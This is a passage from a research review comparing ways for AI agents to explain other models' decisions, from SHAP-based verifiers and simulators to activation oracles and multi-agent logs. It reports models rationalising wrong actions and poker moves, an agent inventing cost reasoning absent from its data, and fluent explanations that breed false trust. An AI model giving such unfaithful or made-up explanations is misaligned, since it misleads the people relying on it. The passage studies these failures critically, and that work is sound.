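| DeepSeek-R1 14B | gpt-oss 20B | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen3 30B | 32.5% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | 41.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 41.0% | 40.7% |

The share of faulty explanations removed depends heavily on which model acts as the Verifier. Of the 209 faulty explanations by gpt-oss, Qwen3 rejected 182 and DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 9. (The paper's text gives 164 for Qwen3, which doesn't match its own table.) Skill at explaining didn't predict skill at checking, since Qwen3 wrote the most faulty explanations but was one of the two good Verifiers.

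In the best result, 77.8% of gpt-oss's explanations were sound, compared with 96.4% of the explanations that Qwen3 accepted. Mermigkis and colleagues summarise this result as a rise in accuracy from 77.8% to 95.2%, but 95.2% is the share of Qwen3's verdicts that were correct, including correct rejections, so it is not comparable with 77.8%.

The rewriting step is harder to assess because the measure of success was acceptance by the Verifier. It eventually accepted rewritten versions of 63 or 64 of 65 faulty explanations, depending on the pair of models, but some of these may still have contained errors that it missed. Each explanation took about three minutes in total.

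### One set of scores for three audiences

A doctor and a patient may need different accounts of the same prediction. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system called XstrAI that writes separate explanations for clinicians, patients and data scientists. In their tests, simple classifiers predicted whether a person had diabetes or was at risk of a stroke, and SHAP scored how much each fact about the person had contributed. The system then works as follows:

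1. Software puts the prediction, the SHAP scores and the rules for writing about them on an "ExplanationCard", which no agent can change. All three audiences' explanations start from the same card.
2. The Framer, a language model, plans the explanation for one audience, including the order of the facts, the tone and any warnings.
3. The Narrator writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. The Reviewer, which is a different model, compares the text with the card and checks that it suits the audience. It also looks for medical advice and for claims that a factor caused the illness. It can send the work back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, at most twice.

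In one case, the Narrator listed a stroke patient's most important factors under a heading about why the model had given a positive prediction. The Reviewer flagged that two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had negative scores, so they had counted against that prediction. It sent the text back with instructions to separate the factors that supported the prediction from those that counted against it.

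Musicco and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 rank XstrAI's texts against those of several simpler systems. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients. For data scientists it came third, behind two models given a single prompt naming the audience. So three agents aren't always better than one good prompt, at least for readers who mainly want the numbers. The judges disagreed a good deal about the texts for clinicians, which makes XstrAI's first place with that audience less convincing.

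The patient texts were the least faithful to the SHAP scores. Another model read the explanations and recorded whether each factor had raised or lowered the prediction. Its records agreed with the scores only 69.8% of the time for XstrAI's patient texts, compared with about 99% for the single-prompt patient texts. Part of the gap may come from omissions. XstrAI's patient texts leave out measurements by design, so they score zero on reporting them correctly. Texts that left out the direction of a factor's effect, or described it vaguely, may have lowered the agreement rate in the same way.

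XstrAI also moved factors up the list, by an average of 0.62 places, if a patient could change them. A patient might therefore read about body mass index before age, even though age had counted for more. This order is sensible for patients, but it misleads them about how the model ranked the factors. Five laypeople who read the patient texts rated them 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.0 for increasing their trust in the system.

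### What attribution scores reveal about the hotel review

Suppose the developer runs occlusion on the review of the Omni Chicago. Deleting every mention of "Chicago" at once lowers the probability of "deceptive" by 0.30, and deleting "dreadful" lowers it by 0.05. An explanation agent that receives these scores can write that the city's name mattered most. This is better than the classifier's own explanation about exaggerated complaints, and a Verifier could detect the error if the agent ranked "dreadful" first.

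But the agent never runs the classifier, so it depends entirely on the scores. Suppose the developer had deleted one word at a time, as occlusion normally does. If two mentions of the city are enough for the label, deleting any one of the three changes nothing, so each mention gets a score near zero. The agent would then report that the city's name didn't matter, and the Verifier, which doesn't run the classifier either, would accept the report because it matched the scores.

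The scores also cover only words that are in the review. If the classifier reacted to a lack of concrete detail, the scores would miss it because there is no word to delete. They also don't show why the city's name matters, so any reason the agent gave would come from its general knowledge, not from the evidence about this classifier.

MAINLE would need the review as a table. The developer might create columns for the review's length, the number of times it names the city and the number of specific facts it contains. The decision tree could show that two mentions of the city are enough for the review to be classified as fake, and that with one mention it would have passed as genuine. It could also show the effect of the lack of detail, which word scores miss. However, it could not include any cause that the developer had not given a column.

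### A simulator that the explainer can question

An explanation agent can learn more if it can run its own experiments. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS for questions about self-driving cars, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" It connects a language model to a driving simulator:

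1. Software describes the traffic scene in words and gives the description to the language model with the user's question.
2. The language model chooses an experiment. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a certain moment, or ask what a vehicle was doing at a certain time.
3. The simulator runs the experiment, and software turns the result into text.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation and either chooses another experiment or stops. It can run at most ten.
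5. It writes a final explanation from everything it has learned.

In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. AXIS removes vehicle 1 from the simulation and infers that the lane change was a response to it. AXIS also simulates vehicle 0 staying in its lane, which turns out to be less safe and less efficient. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 generated nearly the opposite explanation, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

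The choice of experiments follows a theory of how people pick causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drink more than the tree, because a sober driver would not crash in similar situations, while a drunk driver might well crash without that particular tree. AXIS looks for causes that make this kind of difference across several simulated versions of the scene.

The researchers tested five language models on ten scenes, with and without the simulator. Claude 3.5 rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers had written. The simulator raised the average rating for all five models. The smallest gain was GPT-4.1's, from 3.00 to 3.23, which is the source of the paper's claim that AXIS improves perceived correctness by at least 7.7%. The largest was o4-mini's, from 3.59 to 4.23.

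These gains are probably overstated. No people took part, so "perceived" means perceived by Claude. AXIS wrote an explanation after every experiment, and the researchers counted the one that Claude rated best, but the models without a simulator had no such series to choose from. GPT-4.1's gain of 0.23 is smaller than the standard error of either average. Other measures gave mixed results. AXIS's explanations made Claude better at predicting where a vehicle was heading for four of the five models, but worse at predicting its next action for three of them.

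AXIS also did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle. The language models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never tried an experiment with an irrational one. A simulator only gives results for the scenarios that the explanation agent chooses to run. If the simulator imitates the real system badly, an explanation based on those results would describe the simulator rather than the system.

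Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, give the language models much less to do. Their system helps people make plans when they can't meet all their goals. For example, a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match in one day asks how to find time to cook. One language model translates the question into formal logic, a planning algorithm works out that dinner conflicts with the match, and another language model replies that the parent would have to cancel the match. The language models can still mistranslate the question or the answer, but they don't have to work out the reason.

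This approach works only for questions the algorithm can handle. In a pilot study, ordinary users often had trouble thinking of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added another agent to suggest some.

A developer could build something similar for hotel reviews, because the classifier can serve as the simulator. An explanation agent could replace "Chicago" with "the city", then shorten the complaint about the beds, and check the label after each change. These are the tests that earlier sections left to the developer.

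### Several models and one that consolidates

Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, take a different approach, in which the evidence is what other models answered:

1. Several different models receive the same prompt and answer without seeing one another's answers.
2. The system keeps every answer unchanged.
3. A "reasoning agent", which is another language model, compares the answers, drops unsupported claims and writes a single result. It is supposed to trust points on which the models agree and to mark the rest as uncertain.

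Bandara and colleagues argue that the decision is explainable because anyone can look up where the models disagreed. They illustrate the design with applications including news podcasts and medical diagnosis. They put less weight on accuracy scores than on whether people can trace how the system reached its result.

One example shows the danger of relying on agreement between models. Three models assessed a photograph of a patient's teeth for gum inflammation. According to the reference diagnosis, six positions in the lower jaw had moderate or severe inflammation. Only Llama-Vision's output covered the lower jaw, and it identified all six positions and rated four of them correctly. The reasoning agent gave these findings low confidence because they were missing from the other two models' outputs, though it did recommend a second look, which would probably have revealed the problem. The omission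 of the lower jaw from two outputs isn't evidence that it was healthy, and a majority vote would have missed the worst of the disease.

In a second example, a patient has flashbacks to an accident and avoids driving. Two models diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, and a third, Qwen2, answered "Unknown". The reasoning agent suggested that Qwen2 might be more cautious or require more symptoms. It could only guess, because the models had been instructed to reply with only a diagnosis. An explanation agent that sees only the answers can argue for one of them, but it can't report why any model gave its answer.

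If two of three models label the hotel review "deceptive", the consolidating agent can report the vote and describe weaknesses in the review. But if all three base their labels on the city's name, they will agree, and the agent will have no disagreement to investigate.

### Who passed what to whom

When several agents contribute to a decision, explaining the last step may not be enough. Suppose a booking site has one agent that looks up a reviewer's history, another that labels the review and a third that hides fake reviews. The history agent confuses two accounts and reports that the reviewer posted 40 reviews in one day. The labelling agent then labels the review deceptive and gives the 40 reviews as its reason.

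That explanation may be faithful, because the labelling agent did rely on the message. But the fault lies with the history agent, so a developer who tried to fix the labelling agent would be wasting time. The guest also needs to know about the message to contest the decision. To find the fault, someone has to know which agent sent the figure of 40, what record it came from and which agents relied on it.

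*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on explaining agents, concludes that most explanation methods cover single outputs and can't follow responsibility through a whole run. For systems with several agents, it calls for a record of the messages, each agent's role and how the agents coordinated. It proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome, containing a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of every tool, and digital fingerprints of the evidence so that an auditor can detect later changes. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the packet in a working system.

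Developers have logs of multi-agent runs, but the logs are hard to read. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 people who work with multi-agent systems. One of them, describing a loop of three agents, asked, "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?" Another said that agents tend to carry on after something has gone wrong, so the fault may lie many steps before the first visible sign of it.

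The researchers then built a tool, also called XAGEN, to make the logs easier to use:

1. Software turns the log into a flowchart of the agents, their tasks and the tools they used. The parts light up in the order in which they ran.
2. A language model compares the output of each task with the goal of that task, and gives a score and a reason.
3. The user reads the outputs, adds comments and edits the agents' instructions. The language model takes the comments into account when it judges later runs.
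4. The user runs the system again, and the flowchart shows how often each task has succeeded so far.

Eight people used both XAGEN and raw logs with a commercial monitoring tool to repair two workflows that the researchers had deliberately misconfigured. They rated XAGEN higher on all four questions about their experience. They liked the flowchart best, and several said that the language model's comments had helped them find the agent responsible. The study didn't measure whether people found more faults or worked faster with XAGEN, but Wang and colleagues plan to measure both next.

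On the booking site, a tool like this would let the developer trace the figure of 40 back to the history agent. But the language model that scores the tasks might not flag the mistake, because it compares outputs with goals, and a confident report about the wrong account looks like a finished task. It would also need the account records to spot the mistake.

Even a complete log can fail to explain a decision. Suppose the history agent had correctly reported nothing unusual, but the labelling agent still called the review deceptive. The log would show that the labelling agent received the message, but not how the message affected the label. To find out, the developer could change the message and run the labelling agent again, or try to examine the agent's internal computations.

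### Reading the answering model's activations

The last kind of explanation agent reads the activations of the model it is explaining. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train language models to answer questions about such activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle works like this:

1. The answering model processes a text, and software records its activations for some of the tokens.
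2. The developer writes a question for the oracle, with placeholder tokens where the activations should go.
3. Software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders, so the oracle receives them directly and not as written numbers.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a language model, trained on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the answering model had received or what text came just before or after the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could also recover information that wasn't in the text. For example, when a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, an oracle could often name the word from the model's activations.

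An outside reader of this kind might succeed where self-explanation fails, because it could pick up signals in the middle layers that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found can fade before the model answers. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that it would probably work best if its activations resembled those of the answering model.

For the hotel review, the developer could record the classifier's activations just before it wrote "deceptive" and ask the oracle what about the review seemed suspicious. The oracle might answer that the review keeps naming the city. The developer wouldn't need to suspect the city's name beforehand, and the answer could also be something that isn't a word in the review, such as a lack of detail. It might also show that the classifier had been close to writing "genuine".

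The oracle's answer would still need checking, because activations contain a lot of information that a model never uses. The classifier's activations could record that the review names Chicago three times even if this had no effect on the label, just as they probably record that the review is in English. The oracle could also recover the gist of the review from the activations and then guess what a reader would find suspicious. It would then probably mention the exaggerated complaints, and its answer would be no better than the classifier's own.

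To tell these possibilities apart, the developer has to change something and see whether the label changes. For example, they could replace "Chicago" in the review or remove the pattern for the repeated city name from the activations. The oracle helps by suggesting what to change. It needs access to the answering model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to users of their chat models, so an independent auditor could use an oracle on an open model but not on most commercial ones.

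## Whether a separate explanation agent explains better

Asking the answering model "why?" costs almost nothing, so a developer needs a reason to build a separate explanation agent. The case for one goes roughly like this:

1. Self-explanations conflict because the model is rationalising, which means that it produces whatever reasons will defend the answer it gave.
2. A separate agent didn't give the answer, so it doesn't have to defend it.
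3. A separate agent can use evidence that the answering model lacks, such as attribution scores or the results of experiments.
4. If one agent writes all the explanations, users get a single coherent account.
5. A separate agent's explanations are therefore more reliable.

Researchers have rarely tested directly whether a separate agent explains better. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers about people making decisions with language models. In 10 of the papers a language model explained another model's predictions, and in 19 it explained its own. Many of these papers neither evaluated nor discussed whether the explanations were faithful. Most of the useful evidence therefore concerns one step of the argument at a time.

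### Rationalising at the poker table

Rationalising accounts for only some conflicting explanations. Others conflict because the decision itself varied between runs, and no explainer can repair that.

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied rationalising in games of Texas Hold'em poker between language models. With each move, a model wrote a brief reason and a structured record of the considerations behind it. It also kept a profile of every opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers could therefore compare a model's stated reasons with its opponent profiles and its moves. A rule-based program and a language model acting as auditor checked each reason against the move and the state of the game, including the player's estimated chance of winning and the cost of staying in. Before the shared cards appeared, most reasons counted as faithful. Afterwards,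 the share of rationalised reasons rose sharply and stayed about the same for the rest of the hand.

The models gave these reasons along with their moves, so a model can rationalise without having an earlier answer to defend. However, Wang and colleagues also count a reason as rationalised if it is implausible given the state of the game. A model that misjudged its chances, acted on that misjudgement and accurately reported it as its reason could therefore be counted as rationalising. Some of the rise may come from models making worse decisions in harder situations and explaining them accurately.

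### Defending another system's answer

A language model will readily defend an answer it didn't give. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), three language models explained the actions of a separate agent that adjusts electricity generation. When the agent's action was objectively wrong, the models rationalised it 80% to 95% of the time. These figures come from only 20 wrong actions per model, and two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

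Still, the result is unsurprising, because asking why a classifier called a review deceptive means asking for reasons that support "deceptive", whoever chose the label. If the explanation agent is a copy of the classifier, moving the question to it changes nothing unless the developer also changes the prompt or the evidence. Cano Cordoba (2026), in *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, lists a tendency to avoid conflict among the risks of using language models as explainers, along with oversimplification and hallucination (making things up).

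### Swapping the explainer

Mayne and colleagues made the most direct comparison of self-explanations with outsiders' explanations. They first measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers to related cases. They then repeated the measurement with cross-model explanations, replacing each of the model's own explanations with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The observers came from neither family, so none of them was predicting a close relative's answers or reading its explanations. The table gives the normalized gain, which is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed. The last column is calculated from the two gains.

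| Family of the answering model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from outsiders' explanations | Advantage of its own, in points | Share of the gain that outsiders kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

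(Some advantages differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Self-explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations in every model family, even when the outsiders were stronger models, and none of the differences looks like chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But outsiders' explanations produced roughly 90% of the gain, although the outsiders knew only the case and the model's answer. The advantage is also small in practice. If an observer gets 30 of 100 predictions wrong without an explanation, an advantage of 3 points means about one more correct prediction.

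Part of this small advantage may come from reasoning traces. Models in four of the families write a trace before they answer, and the outsiders never saw it. The Gemma models don't write one, and their advantage was the smallest. A developer who has the trace can pass it to the explanation agent.

Gemma's remaining 1.7 points could come from introspection, as Mayne and colleagues suggest, or from consistent habits. A model that generally gives chest pain a lot of weight will tend to mention it when justifying a diagnosis, and will also rely on it in the next case. A fresh copy of the same model would have the same habits, so a separate agent running on that model might keep most of the advantage. The experiment compared different families of model, so it doesn't show that the answering model has to do the explaining itself.

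The outsiders also had an advantage, because the researchers used only those that had given the same answer. They could explain the answer by giving their own reasons for it, which were probably often similar. An explanation agent in a working system will sometimes have to explain an answer it would not have given, and its explanations may then be less useful.

Other studies disagree about whether models explain themselves better than outsiders do. Li and colleagues found that a model learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour, and concluded that the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B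 and Llama 3.1 8B on the results of experiments on themselves and on each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

These three studies trained models for narrow prediction tasks, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary explanations from models without such training, so the results don't strictly contradict one another. Together they suggest that any benefit of self-knowledge is too small and too dependent on the task to determine whether the model itself or a separate agent should explain a decision.

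Mayne and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that external explanation methods cannot replicate the advantage of self-knowledge. Their experiment doesn't support that. The outside explainers had no attribution scores, simulator or access to activations, so the experiment didn't test the designs meant to give a separate agent better evidence.

### Evidence that helps and evidence that doesn't

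Karvonen and colleagues tested whether access to a model's activations helps a separate agent predict that model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviour by open models, mostly in real conversations, and edited the prompts to see which changes made the behaviour more or less common. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then read a conversation and estimated whether an edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, the agent could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the model's activations, either an activation oracle or one of two alternatives. Karvonen had also led the work on activation oracles.

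None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either model in the main test. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. The tools usually reported the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely how the two were connected. One tool explicitly stated a causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

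This is a serious problem for designs that rely on reading activations alone. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tool helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such training leaves unusual traces. But the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually features of the prompt, which the agent can already read.

The agent in this test could not edit the prompt, since that would have given it the answer. An explanation agent in practice has no such restriction, and the system that Karvonen and colleagues built to create the test is a good example of one:

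1. The model under study answers each of tens of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. The investigator writes an explanation, and a separate judge scores how well the experiments support it.

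In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum, which takes a "max" and a "min". In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

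The investigator came up with the idea itself, so nobody had to suspect the names in advance. An agent like this could discover that "Chicago" affects the hotel classifier even if the developer never suspected it. Each investigation costs $1 to $2, which is cheap enough for tracing a fault or handling a guest's complaint, but not for explaining every label on a large site.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they score predictions only against the measured results. The experiments are therefore more trustworthy than the explanations, and a user should be able to see both.

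The outside auditors in the poker study also did best on questions the evidence could settle. They saw the full record of each decision, including the opponent profiles. They were right at least 94.8% of the time about whether a player had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait, which could be checked against the game's statistics. But their ratings of the faithfulness of a player's reasons had correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 with the rule-based check, and the agreement weakened once shared cards were on the table. Some disagreement was likely because the auditors rated the player's reasoning, while the rule-based check was applied to the move. Still, seeing the full record did not make faithfulness easy to judge.

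Without such a record, an explainer that saw only the cards and the bets could not have reported that the opponent profiles affected the model's moves. When Wang and colleagues raised or lowered one trait in a profile and left everything else the same, the model changed its move about a quarter of the time. Some of those moves would have changed on a rerun anyway, but nearly 90% of the shifts went in the expected direction.

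Montese, Alvarez-Napagao and Gimenez-Abalos argue that how developers build an agent limits which questions about its behaviour anyone can answer reliably, and that adding language models affects how reliable the explanations are. In MAINLE, for example, the last agent could explain how the classifier had labelled a flower but could only infer the label of an altered flower.

Outside explanations can still help people understand an agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's future actions more accurately when they had explanations written by a language model. This doesn't show whether the agent could have explained itself just as well.

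### One account or eleven

A single explanation agent can still give different accounts of the same decision. It is usually a language model, so its explanations can vary from run to run, and they can also change as it gathers more evidence. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tracked how one agent's explanations changed over 11 rounds.

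The researchers trained a model to predict rice yields from soil, weather and farming practices in 28 Japanese fields. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chart of the model's SHAP scores and asked it for advice for farmers. In each of the next ten rounds, Claude looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code for further analyses, received the results and rewrote the advice. Twelve crop scientists, who didn't know which round they were reading, scored every version from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. Fourteen language models also scored every version on the same criteria.

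| | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists' average score | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models' average score | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The advice did improve at first. The first version told farmers to keep shallow water on the fields in hot periods. By round 3, the advice gave a depth of 3 to 5 cm for cool periods and recommended protective measures if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. Later rounds kept adding analysis until the agent had produced 93 figures, and the advice became long and hard to use. The crop scientists kept giving it higher scores for dealing with costs, even though the data contained nothing about costs and the agent had made up the economic reasoning.

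The language models ranked the rounds in a broadly similar order to the scientists, but gave much higher scores. They also rated the last version above the first, while the scientists rated it well below. A developer who relied only on a language model would have concluded that the ten rounds had improved the advice.

None of the seven criteria measured whether the advice was faithful to the yield model. The best version was the one crop scientists found most useful, which may not be the one that best described the model's predictions. Advice about water depth also goes beyond what SHAP scores can support, because a feature can influence a prediction without affecting the yield.

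Even a perfectly stable explanation can mislead if it hides disagreement between attribution methods. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) object to explanation agents for this reason in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*. When the classifier calls a review fake, for example, SHAP might give the most credit to "Chicago" and LIME to "dreadful". An agent that has to write one simple explanation will probably pick one or blend them, and the reader won't know that the methods disagreed. An explanation can also mislead when the decisions themselves are erratic. If the classifier labels two nearly identical reviews differently for no good reason, a coherent explanation of both labels has to be wrong about at least one of them.

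### Explanations that persuade too well

Even when an explanation agent reports sound evidence accurately, its readers may make worse use of the system. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The system was right 70% of the time.

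One group received only the advice. The others could also look at five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change that would reverse the advice. Some used a dashboard, some a scripted chat with buttons, and some a chat with a GPT-4 agent that ran the same explanation methods and put the results into words. Another version of the scripted chat highlighted the features that the participant had relied on and compared them with those the system had relied on.

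| What participants had | Kept a right decision when the advice was wrong | Gave up a wrong decision when the advice was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the participant's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat with the GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was right, so overall accuracy barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. People who had been right were least likely to keep their decision when they used the GPT-4 agent. They kept it 11% of the time, compared with 29% with the dashboard. People who used the agent were also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the system. Yet they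 spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

He and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of understanding, in which a fluent conversation makes people feel they know how the system works. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might describe the evidence better, but better prose could also strengthen the illusion. The dashboard and the agent drew on the same methods, so a lack of evidence probably doesn't explain the agent's worse result.

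Other kinds of explainer can have this problem too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge whether a language model's answers were correct when they had no way to check. Reasoning traces, summaries of traces and post-hoc explanations could all make wrong answers harder to spot. The exception was an explanation that gave the case for and against the answer, which produced the least false trust while people still detected errors well.

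### A devil's advocate

Suh and colleagues instead propose making the explanation agent a devil's advocate that challenges the system's output and the usual explanation of it. Their suggested prompts have the agent point out where attribution methods disagree, describe small changes that would reverse the decision, and warn users when a method's assumptions may not hold. For the hotel review, the agent might report that SHAP and LIME favour different words and that the label would change if the guest had written "the city" instead of "Chicago".

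Suh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these prompts. They also cite an earlier study in which users least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance. The study of false trust is encouraging because its two-sided explanations resemble the proposal. The loan study is less encouraging, because its chat about the participants' own reasons was meant to make them think more critically but did no better than the ordinary scripted chat. However, the chat about reasons mainly compared the participant's reasons with the system's and did not argue that the system was wrong.

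An agent told to object can also invent objections. If it always finds something wrong, users may start to ignore it or reject good decisions. A devil's advocate therefore needs evidence as much as any other explainer. For example, it should claim that the label would change without "Chicago" only if it has run the classifier to check.

### Arguments and causes

Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat explanations as arguments to weigh. They welcome different models arguing for different answers, with a person making the decision. One agent might argue that the review of the Omni Chicago is fake because its complaints are exaggerated. Another might reply that a guest who really waited three and a half hours for a room would be angry enough to exaggerate. A human moderator can reread the review and decide which argument is better. Contradictory explanations are useful here because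 the moderator can compare them, and merging them into one account would prevent that comparison.

But Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They want explanations to be both faithful and useful for making decisions. When a language model puts the output of another explanation method into words, they recommend constrained prompts, a fixed output structure and a step that verifies the text.

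This condition is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat explanations as arguments, since a moderator can weigh an argument whether or not it influenced the classifier. The condition makes more sense for actions that depend on how the classifier works. Suppose the site removes the review, and an explanation agent tells the guest that the complaints lacked detail. The guest adds the room number, the dates and the receptionist's name, and resubmits it. If the classifier had reacted to the three mentions of Chicago, it will remove the new version too.
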